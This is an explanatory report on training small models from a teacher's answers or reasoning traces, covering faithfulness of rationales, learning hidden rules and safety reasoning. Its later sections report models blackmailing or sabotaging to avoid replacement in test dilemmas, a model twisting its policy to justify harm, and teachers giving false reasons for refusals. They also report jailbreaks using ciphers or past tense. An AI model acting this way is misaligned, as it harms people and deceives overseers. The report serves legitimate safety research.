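Bare answers can also teach a student not to reason at all. Griot and colleagues made their answer-only data by removing the whole block of reasoning from each response, leaving only the final answer. Each example makes the student more likely to begin its response with the answer. After LoRA training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B wrote two tokens per question, compared with roughly 3,500 after training on full traces. Qwen3.5-0.8B wrote four, compared with roughly 3,000.

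These students were not already reasoning models, so they had no established habit of reasoning to lose. The only student in the study that already reasoned, gpt-oss-20B, was not trained on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues also used ordinary chat models as students.

Crusoe's *Preserving the trace*, a guide from a company that sells computing services, warns that reasoning models are vulnerable to this kind of loss. Developers typically add the reasoning habit late in training, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the guide says fine-tuning damages what this late stage added. A vendor's guide is weak support for a general claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If it works as described, fine-tuning a reasoning model on thousands of short refund decisions could make it worse at mathematics.

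The muted students suggest a way to avoid this. Their training gave no direct feedback on the reasoning, but the 4-billion-parameter student still wrote 15,600 tokens per task on OfficeQA Pro, about a third fewer than before training. A developer with only questions and answers could similarly let the student write its own trace and then train it only on the answer. That would keep the teacher's reasoning out of the data without teaching the student to skip its own. However, if the student works out the refund limit, it may write the figure in its trace.

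## Must a rationale be true to teach the student something?

A rationale doesn't have to be true to make a student more accurate. Students have improved after training on scrambled explanations, on traces that end in wrong answers and on traces written for a different problem. Mistakes within a rationale usually lower the student's accuracy only a little, but disconnected steps can lower it a lot if the student has to write such a rationale before it answers. Students also learn from rationales how to explain their answers, and false rationales can make those explanations less trustworthy.

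### Explanations that come after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, gave an early demonstration with small models and multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength". They trained one student on answers alone, one on rationales followed by answers, and one on answers followed by rationales. They then repeated the training with the words of each rationale in random order.

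The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options and guessing scores 20%.

| Training data | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

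Putting the answer before the rationale worked best for every student on all three datasets in the study. A student trained this way answers before it writes any rationale, so the gain from rationales must come during training. To predict words such as "strength" and "throw", the student has to connect bodybuilders with throwing, and the same adjustments to its parameters probably help it choose the answer.

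The choice of words mattered much more than their order. When the researchers kept only the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer, out of about 36 in an average rationale, GPT-2 scored 71.3%. When they instead used 15 words similar in meaning to the answer, it scored 63.8%, barely more than with no rationale.

The shuffled rationales did great harm when they came before the answer, because the student had to write a jumble of words and then base its answer on that jumble. The rationale in the example contains the letter of the correct option, so during training a student could copy that letter instead of working out the answer. After training, it would have to produce the right letter itself, somewhere in the jumble.

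The same weakness affects the unshuffled version. Wadhwa and colleagues showed the teacher the correct answer before it wrote each rationale, and the rationale about the bodybuilder gives the answer in its first few words. A student that imitates it gives the answer before its reasons, even when the rationale is placed before the final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning before answering is useless, especially since common-sense questions need little calculation.

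It does show that an unfaithful rationale can raise accuracy. The answers came from the datasets, not from the teacher, so the teacher's rationales can't describe how anyone reached them.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes, where a program can check every step of a trace. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct route. The traces recorded the standard search method A*, listing the squares it considered and its estimates of the remaining distance. In one version of the data, the researchers swapped the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct route but came with the trace from an unrelated maze.

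A model trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On a second set of mazes with open, cave-like spaces, the model trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained with correct traces. The gap remained large when the researchers repeated that training from different starting parameters.

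Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back up. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests that a model can use reasoning tokens to store the state of a calculation between steps, whatever the words mean in English, so a trace could help without making sense to a reader. This explanation fits the swapped traces poorly, because their tokens have nothing to do with the maze at hand and so probably store little about it. The extra text may instead let the network do more computation on the maze before it outputs a route. Wadhwa and colleagues found some support for this idea when they put a row of identical filler tokens before GPT-2's answer. Accuracy rose, but never as high as with real rationales.

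The advantage of swapped traces disappeared in a model that had already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, with the traces written as English sentences. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved, with a row for each way of generating the mazes.

| Test mazes | Routes alone | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
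| Kruskal | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Searchformer | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But routes alone also greatly improved on it, and did better than swapped traces on four of the five kinds of maze. The content of the trace did matter for this student, since correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes.

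### False facts in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar test by another team from the same research group, using questions about short texts. The team built each rationale by rule. A correct rationale named the type of question and quoted the facts needed to answer it. For a question about where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University, it quoted the sentence about his job at the History Museum of Armenia. An incorrect rationale named the wrong type of question and quoted irrelevant facts, such as a job in Lisbon, but was still followed by the correct answer.

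| Dataset | Student | Answers alone | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
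| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The best training data depended on the dataset and the student. On the date questions, both small students did best with incorrect rationales, but the larger Llama did worst with them. The test had 950 questions, so the small students' gains over training on answers alone could be due to chance, but Qwen's 11-point gap between incorrect and correct rationales is too large to be explained that way.

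The incorrect rationales didn't always teach the students to cite the wrong facts. On MARCO QA, Qwen picked the relevant text in 52.5% of cases after training on incorrect rationales and 40.6% after training on correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that students learn the layout of a rationale but not its meaning. That could explain why errors do little harm, but when a student corrects some of the errors, its results are weaker evidence about whether false reasoning helps.

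### Wrong steps and broken order

Experiments on the long traces of reasoning models show more clearly which flaws matter. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. (This Berkeley team is not the one that found long traces harmful to small students.) They damaged the traces in different ways and measured the student's average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

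| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

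Training on traces that reached a wrong answer lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, and three problems from the AIME competition account for 2.5 of those points. Shuffling the steps within the traces eliminated the benefit of training. The student trained on shuffled steps still wrote long traces full of words such as "Alternatively", but it began over 92% of its responses by reconsidering something it hadn't yet written.

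A single mistake in a long trace may be enough to produce a wrong answer, and the other steps can still teach a student to try an approach, check it and turn back. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found the same with far more data, collecting 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces for 3,000 mathematics questions. Students trained only on the incorrect traces kept most of the gain in mathematics, and the difference was also small in general reasoning, science and programming.

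Replacing every step with steps from other problems is much like swapping the maze traces, yet it left the student worse than it was before training. There are two likely reasons. A swapped maze trace was still one orderly search, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems. The maze models were also trained from scratch, whereas Qwen2.5 could already solve more than half of the problems, so training could make it worse. Qwen3-8B's results on the mazes favour the second explanation. Swapping whole traces among mathematics problems would help to distinguish between these explanations.

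Invented traces can also be good training data. In the reconstruction experiments, traces that another model wrote to fit the teacher's answers often worked as well as the originals or better. *TraceForge* (2026) trains its trace generator on reasoning from the student's own model family and aims for a useful trace rather than an exact copy of the hidden one.

### Teachers that already know the answer

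Developers sometimes show the teacher the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it. This gives them a rationale for every question, including ones the teacher can't solve. But the teacher may then justify the answer instead of deriving it.

In mathematics, showing the teacher the answer before it writes a rationale can seriously harm the student. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of training data that differed only in whether the teacher saw the answer, and showing it lowered the student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Checking the final answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, since a rationale written backwards from the right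 answer also ends with the right answer.

A student that imitates such traces learns to state an answer and then argue for it, but in use it is not given the answer, so it has to guess. Guessing does little harm when the student can recognise the right option at once, as it often can with common-sense questions, but in mathematics a first guess is usually worse than a calculated answer.

Showing the answer occasionally may be safe. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several ways of writing traces. Using the correct answer to replace or repair only the traces that had gone wrong improved the results, but revealing it every time made them worse.

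### The answer-swap test

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, directly tested whether a teacher derives its answers. They put a randomly chosen wrong answer in the place meant for the correct one, had the teacher write a full response, and counted how often the response ended with that wrong answer. A teacher that works out the answer itself should rarely end with the wrong one.

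The teacher ended with the false answer on 26 of 44 science questions (59.1%) and 25 of 40 biology questions (62.5%). In one kind of response, it argued for option A and ruled out the rest, although C was correct.

Some matches would happen by chance. A teacher that gets 52.7% of four-option questions right makes mistakes on 47.3%, and if it spreads those evenly over the three wrong options, it picks any given one

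(1 − 0.527) / 3 ≈ 15.8%

of the time. That is the chance rate for a second teacher, which had learned the task from examples and never saw the answer to the question at hand. It matched the chosen wrong answer in 15.9% of science questions and 12.5% of biology questions.

The second teacher was certain to score low because its prompt had no place for an answer, so the more informative comparison is between the first teacher's score and its own chance rate of 13% to 14%. The samples are small, but a gap of more than 45 points is far too large to be luck. A model might reasonably accept an answer that its prompt presents as correct. The problem is that its rationale then gives scientific reasons for the answer and doesn't mention the prompt.

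Ma and colleagues argue that students inherit this habit, but they tested only the teachers for it. Their students' accuracy gives the claim some support. In science, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student improved only from 29.3% to 30.3% with the teacher that saw the answers, but reached 51.0% with the other teacher. However, the other teacher had been trained on the task and so had more to pass on.

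Their preferred method doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. The biology examples used to train the second teacher had no real explanations, so the researchers showed a much larger model the correct answers and asked it to write explanations.

### Making the student act on its reasons

Even if the teacher's rationales are sound, a student may write a rationale that has no effect on its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *SCOTT* with two changes to ordinary distillation.

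The first makes the teacher's rationale depend more on the answer. For each possible next token t, the method compares its probability when the teacher sees the correct answer with its probability when the teacher sees a wrong one or none:

G(t) = log [ P(t | question, correct answer) / P(t | question, other answer) ]

The new method adds G to each token's usual score, where G is the log of the token's probability with the correct answer divided by its probability with a wrong one. Suppose "spine" has a probability of 0.02 with the correct answer and 0.005 with a wrong one. Then G is log 4, or about 1.4, and the teacher becomes more likely to write "spine". A word that is equally likely either way gets no boost. When asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote with the ordinary method that the back is not a fruit. With the new method, it explained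 that the spine supports the body. In a human evaluation of 100 rationales, the share that supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%.

The second change trains the student to give the answer its rationale supports, even when the rationale is false. In the refund case, the student would see the question about the boots with a false rationale: "This account has had only two refunds in 90 days, so the exception doesn't apply." Training would reward it for approving the refund. Since the same question now appears with different answers, the student has to use the rationale to choose between them. A label marks these examples so that the student doesn't confuse them with normal ones.

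Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. Both changes improved faithfulness, and accuracy stayed about the same. They also replaced half the tokens in students' rationales with random ones. This lowered the CommonsenseQA accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales by as little as 1.1%, which suggests that the student hardly used its rationales. The accuracy of SCOTT's students fell more. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, presumably because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

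In SCOTT, Wang and colleagues reject the advice to put the rationale after the answer, because a rationale written afterwards can't influence the decision. Yet that order gave small students the best accuracy. The stated reasons then have no effect on the answer, although they can still happen to be accurate.

To prevent shortcuts between question and answer, SCOTT shows the teacher the answer and ties the rationale to it more tightly. Ma and colleagues later cited SCOTT's warning about these shortcuts but kept the answer out of the teacher's prompt instead. SCOTT's method can make a rationale support the answer and make the student follow the rationale, but it can't ensure that the teacher could have reached the answer that way. No direct follow-up seems to have tried SCOTT's training on today's reasoning models.

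### Right answers with worse explanations

Distillation can improve a student's answers while making its explanations worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the steps of a medical model's reasoning before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both times, the share of steps with errors, excluding those too uncertain to judge, rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A reader who trusted an explanation because the answer was right would have been misled more often after distillation.

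Models trained on valid traces can still produce invalid ones alongside correct answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid traces for school mathematics, and on the hardest test problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Reinforcement learning can make invalid traces more common among correct answers, because it usually rewards only the final answer. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to the model trained on correct traces for cave-like mazes, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

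An invalid trace isn't necessarily unfaithful, but neither kind gives a reader a sound reason to accept the answer.

### Asking both students why they refused

Suppose the shop trains one student on the support model's traces and answers, and another on the answers alone, then asks each why it refused to refund the boots. No one seems to have published this comparison, but related results suggest what would happen.

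The student trained on answers has not practiced giving reasons for its decisions. Ma and colleagues report that when a teacher had learned only from answers, its student's reasoning shrank to restating the answer, though they give no figures. The shop's student might similarly reply only that the order isn't eligible. If pressed for a reason, it could give a plausible guess based on refund policies it read about in earlier training.

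The student trained on traces would probably say that the account had three refunds in 90 days. That explanation is more useful, and it is usually true if the teacher's traces usually were. But in the earlier example, the teacher refused 30 valid claims because the customers were rude, and it gave a false reason each time. A student that had learned both habits would explain such refusals as confidently as justified ones.

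Readers can't be expected to tell a true rationale from a false one. In a study by Bhambri and colleagues, 100 people rated rationales for how well they explained the model's conclusion. The rule-based rationales scored 4.86 out of 5 and DeepSeek-R1's traces 3.31, although training on the R1 traces produced the most accurate student in all but one case. The ratings reflect how easy each text was to follow, because the participants had no way of knowing what had produced the answer.

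The shop could compare the two students by checking whose explanations better help a separate model predict that student's decisions on altered claims, as in the earlier tests on teachers.

### What remains of the faithfulness objection

If the goal is an accurate student, developers have little reason to discard a coherent trace merely because it may not describe how the teacher reached its answer. They have more reason to discard mathematics traces from a teacher that saw the answer first, because the student learns a bad method from them and loses accuracy, rather than because the traces are unfaithful.

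The objection is much stronger when people rely on the student's explanations, for example to settle a complaint or check for bias. Training on unfaithful rationales can teach a student to give convincing reasons that had no part in its decision. Leaving those rationales out doesn't teach it to give true reasons either. If the shop needs to tell a customer why it refused a refund, it should itself check the account record against the rule, whichever student it uses.

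## Does the student learn the hidden rule or only something that resembles it?

A student can learn a hidden rule from answers alone if its training data include cases where similar rules would give different answers. Without such cases, it may learn a simpler rule that does nearly as well on ordinary tests. Explaining to the student why the teacher behaves as it does often helps in situations unlike the training data, but not always. The explanation needn't come from a reasoning trace.

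### Taking the instructions away

Context distillation goes back at least to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave it a general form. The teacher and the student start out as the same model, so the student can learn only from the difference between their prompts. The developer supplies four things, which in the refund case would be:

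1. a stock of inputs, such as customers' messages with their account records;
2. a teacher's prompt, which puts the refund rule in front of each message;
3. a student's prompt, which contains only the message and the record;
4. an extractor, which cuts the final reply out of whatever the teacher writes.

For each input x, the teacher reads the longer prompt and writes an output y, which may include its working. The extractor f keeps only the reply, f(y). Training then adjusts the student to maximise the average of

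log p_S( f(y) | student's prompt for x )

while the teacher stays fixed. If the extractor removes the working, this is output-only supervision.

Snell and colleagues tried the method on ten language tasks, scoring each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. Before distillation, the student scored 9.0 without instructions, while the teacher scored 43.4 with them. After distillation, the student scored 34.7 without instructions, closing about three quarters of the gap, and processed about one-eleventh as many input tokens per question as the teacher.

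In another experiment the teacher's prompt also explained why certain sample answers were right or wrong. The student tended to improve most on the tasks where these explanations had most improved the teacher. An explanation in the teacher's prompt can affect the student only by changing the teacher's output, so the student usually wouldn't learn why the shop chose $180.

### Feedback on the student's own attempts

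Newer versions use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, so researchers call the method on-policy self-distillation. The teacher also sees the hidden material, which researchers call privileged information.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer to the question should contain. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78% when the rubric was in its prompt. Training raised the student's score, measured without the rubric, from 25.1% to 37.0%. The student seems to have kept about a quarter of the gain, though this is a rough estimate because the two comparisons start from different scores. Each question has its own rubric, so on a new question the student can use only what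 good medical answers have in common. A refund rule should be easier to learn because it stays the same for every customer.

For students that reason before answering, Rezaei and colleagues left the reasoning out of the loss, because the teacher might otherwise train the student to mention a rubric the student never sees. Training on the final response alone improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

A higher score doesn't prove that the student learned the hidden material. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this with worked solutions to math problems. Their student, Qwen3-8B, answered without extended reasoning. The teacher was the same model, with its thinking mode on or off, and saw the correct solution, a solution to a different problem, or no solution.

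| Training | Average of four mathematics tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Teacher not thinking, correct solution | 59.5 | 49.2 |
| Teacher not thinking, another problem's solution | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Thinking teacher, correct solution | 59.4 | 52.8 |
| Thinking teacher, no solution | 60.3 | 51.1 |

The correct solutions can't explain these gains, since students did as well or better without them. Qwen3-8B probably had much of the ability already and used it only in thinking mode. Consistent with this, the student's predictions moved more towards the model's thinking mode than in the direction the solution pushed the teacher. But prompts built from unrelated problems produced much the same pattern, so Shrestha and Tessier don't treat it as proof. They also trained each student only once. For their smaller students, though, adding the correct solution to a thinking teacher's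 prompt helped on most of the competition tests.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested six kinds of reference, from a bare answer to a full trace, all ending in the same answer. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no reference, 2.4 with full traces and 3.1 with polished solutions. It gained 1.7 even when given another problem's answer. The advantage of polished solutions was not significant after correcting for testing six kinds. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, full traces at one stage of training raised the student's score by 2 points when it reasoned before answering, but lowered it by more than 10 points when it answered directly.

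No student could have learned this shop's $180 limit before this training. But its score could still rise because it learned to read account records more carefully, or because it used refund policies from earlier training. To separate these effects from learning the rule, the shop could train another student in the same way with a teacher that has no refund rule, or has a different shop's rule. Only the difference between the two students' scores would be evidence that the first had learned this shop's rule.

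### Two rules that agree on 980 claims in 1,000

A student may learn the wrong rule even from the shop's own teacher. Suppose the shop tests the student on 1,000 ordinary claims. Of these, 800 are for $180 or less, and 20 of those 800 come from accounts with three refunds in the past 90 days. The teacher approves 780 claims and refuses 220.

A student that learned only "refuse large refunds", with the cut-off at $180, agrees with the teacher on 980 of 1,000 claims, a score of 98%. It approves all 20 claims that fall under the exception, so it is wrong every time the two rules differ. Testing it on another 10,000 ordinary claims would give about the same score.

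If the training data have the same mix, the real rule has a lower loss, but only slightly. On the decision to approve or refuse alone, a student that knows only the overall refusal rate has an average loss of 0.527. A student that knows the limit but ignores account history can lower this to 0.094 at best, by giving approval a probability of 97.5% on small claims. Learning the limit therefore removes 82% of the loss, and learning the exception removes the other 18%. A developer who stops training early, or has few examples, could easily end up with a student that knows only the limit. If the data contain no claims that fall under the exception, both rules fit perfectly and have the same loss.

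The shop can find out which rule the student uses by testing it on claims for which the candidate rules give different answers. The table includes another wrong rule the student might have learned, which is to refuse anyone with a recent refund.

| Test claim | Real rule | "Refuse large refunds" | "Refuse anyone with a recent refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140, no recent refunds | Approve | Approve | Approve |
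| $400, no recent refunds | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| $140, three refunds in 90 days | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| $140, two refunds in 90 days | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| $140, three refunds, one of them 95 days ago | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The most useful test claims come in pairs that differ in one detail, as they do when testing a teacher's explanations. If the number of recent refunds rises from two to three, a student that learned the real rule approves the first claim and refuses the second, while one that uses only the price approves both. The shop can check whether tone or product matters by repeating the pair with a polite message, or with a kettle instead of boots.

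The 20 claims from the ordinary test are too few to measure reliability. A student that mishandles the exception one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting all 20 right. The shop can write 100 such claims in an afternoon, and the same student would almost certainly fail at least one of them.

### Experiments with two possible rules

Snell and colleagues ran into this problem when they taught a student to connect numbers with four tasks. For example, "[0]" before a text meant that the student should judge whether the text was positive or negative. They then reassigned the numbers to see whether new training would overwrite the old.

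One student saw each task's number only with texts from that task, so it could ignore the number and go by the kind of text, always judging sentiment when it saw a film review. Another student saw every number with texts from all four tasks. When the numbers matched the texts, the students scored about the same, 68% and 70%. Snell and colleagues then put the wrong number in front of each text and measured how often each student still did the task the text suggested. A student that obeyed the number should score low. The student trained on mixed texts scored 16%, but the other scored 61%, so it had mostly learned to ignore the number.

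In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a larger version, in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a seven-clause charter or by maximising profit. They first trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents, half about dispatchers who follow one of the two policies and half general text. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 decisions in which both policies picked the same ship.

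When the policies later disagreed, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The training decisions fitted both policies, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy used. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with cases in which the opposite policy won. Despite the very large number of documents used earlier, charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in one copy, and profit choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other.

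The student's description of its own rule would not have revealed the change. In conversation, the copy that had mostly stopped following the charter knew its clauses and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the copy that still followed it. So the shop can't find out by asking its student which refund rule it uses.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that earlier training affects how a model interprets ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements of taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a belief in affordable goods, and it later preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion. The other had first been trained on documents that attributed them to pro-American values, and it later took more pro-American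 positions on politics.

### Traces that cite the written rule

If examples fit several rules, a developer can state the intended rule in the training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with its safety policies for the o1 family of reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy in its prompt along with a user's request, and have it write a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
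3. Keep the better responses, as scored by another model that can see the policy.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the traces and answers.
5. Use reinforcement learning to improve how the model reasons about the policy.

This is context distillation that keeps the reasoning trace. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for an illicit website without the police tracing the payment. The model decodes the request, recalls that its policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

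OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the policy from them, which takes more data and puts the boundaries in the wrong places. It reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, can reason before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy text in the training traces contributed.

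*ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the safety reasoning from a student's training data and kept the rest. The average harmfulness score rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for a student with 7 billion parameters and from 19.1% to 33.7% for one with 8 billion, but fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, for one with 0.6 billion. The increases may be partly due to the larger students having to switch between reasoning on ordinary questions and not reasoning on dangerous ones, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

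Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer dangerous requests with "I'm sorry" and little else. With only 800 such examples, the model refused most plainly worded dangerous requests, but it often complied when the same kind of request came in a cipher, in the past tense or with a persuasive story. The model's representations of these disguised requests lay among those of harmless ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the usual wording of a dangerous request.

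They argue that the model had the knowledge to refuse but failed to use it, because sampling up to 128 responses to each disguised request produced at least one safe response far more often. This standard is generous, as it is for repeated attempts to get a trace that mentions a hint, because a model that responds safely only 2% of the time would still pass about 92% of the time. Their training method provides better support. A teacher reasons through each request under written guidelines, and the student learns the reasoning without seeing the guidelines. These students handled disguised requests much better.

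*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on 5,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies raised the share of safe responses from 76% to 96% on familiar kinds of request and from 31% to 86% on unfamiliar ones. Conventional safety training generalized less well to unfamiliar requests.

Other results are less favourable. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that one set of safety traces improved safety while two others did little or made models less safe, and that training on safety traces often reduced reasoning ability. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that having models refer to detailed written codes improved harmlessness only some of the time and consistently made them less helpful, and that simple codes with example cases worked better. For the shop, that would mean a short statement of the rule with a few decided claims on either side of each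 boundary.

### Reasons in the visible answer

A student can also learn reasons from the answer itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra prompt instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. This cut the rate to about 3%. The comparison gave much the same result when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

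Both sets of transcripts showed good behaviour, so something else in the text caused the difference. Kutasov and colleagues credit the reasoning, although the instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways. They had switched off extended thinking, so all the reasons appeared in the replies a user would see. Under the definition used for distillation, this was output-only supervision.

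Another dataset consists of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These are much less like the test, but three million tokens of them matched the result of about 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas. The model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

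The shop could likewise have its teacher explain refusals to customers: "This account has had three refunds in the past 90 days, so I can't offer another." The student would learn the exception far more directly from such replies than from bare refusals, but customers would learn it too, and the shop wanted to hide it from them.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of supplying reasons. They tested Qwen models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it.

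| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned | Qwen3-32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with traces, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the rules, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models trained first on the documents and then on conversations without traces still did better than models trained only on conversations with traces. But with far more conversations, Qwen3-32B nearly stopped misbehaving even without the documents, as long as the conversations included traces.

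The content of the documents mattered too. After training on rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policy to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents have to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value, not just mention both.

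Documents of this kind don't suit a developer who leaves out traces to keep a rule secret, since they state the rule outright.

They also worked less well in the shipping experiments. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading the documents raised the share of correct choices on the other two clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma-3-27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues used public methods and a simplified training process, so a large developer might get better results.

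### When answers alone were enough

The documents made no difference on the five clauses that the decisions did illustrate. Models that had never read about the charter learned these clauses fully from the decisions alone.

Several of the other experiments include a success of this kind. Llama learned to refuse plainly worded dangerous requests from training on bare refusals. The student that saw every number with every kind of text learned to follow the number. Snell and colleagues had a model solve eight-digit addition problems step by step, then trained it on its answers alone, and it learned to add without writing the steps.

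In each case, the researchers tested the student in the kind of situation its training examples covered. Where another rule could have explained the answers, as with the numbered tasks, the successful student had also seen examples that ruled out the other rule. Such success does not always extend to other situations. Anthropic brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero by training it on synthetic dilemmas, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

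The gains in mathematics without a correct solution have a different explanation, since the students mostly seem to have recovered an ability they already had.

The refund rule is one of the easy cases because it depends on a price and a few dates. The shop can invent claims that cover every relevant combination of these, have the teacher decide them, and train the student on the decisions without revealing the rule's wording. It should include many more claims under the exception than real customers would supply, and hold back some combinations for testing. An instruction such as "be generous to loyal customers" would be much harder to pass on this way, because the shop can't list in advance every situation where it might apply.

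## Do character traits pass through answers alone?

Character traits can pass from teacher to student through answers alone, without reasoning traces, even when the answers have nothing to do with the trait. A trait is any stable tendency, such as a taste, a tone or a readiness to refuse. Traits pass most easily when the teacher and student began as copies of the same model, and often pass weakly or not at all between different models. A student can also copy its teacher's manner without its values, so a similar tone is poor evidence that the student will make the same choices.

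### A love of cats passed on in numbers

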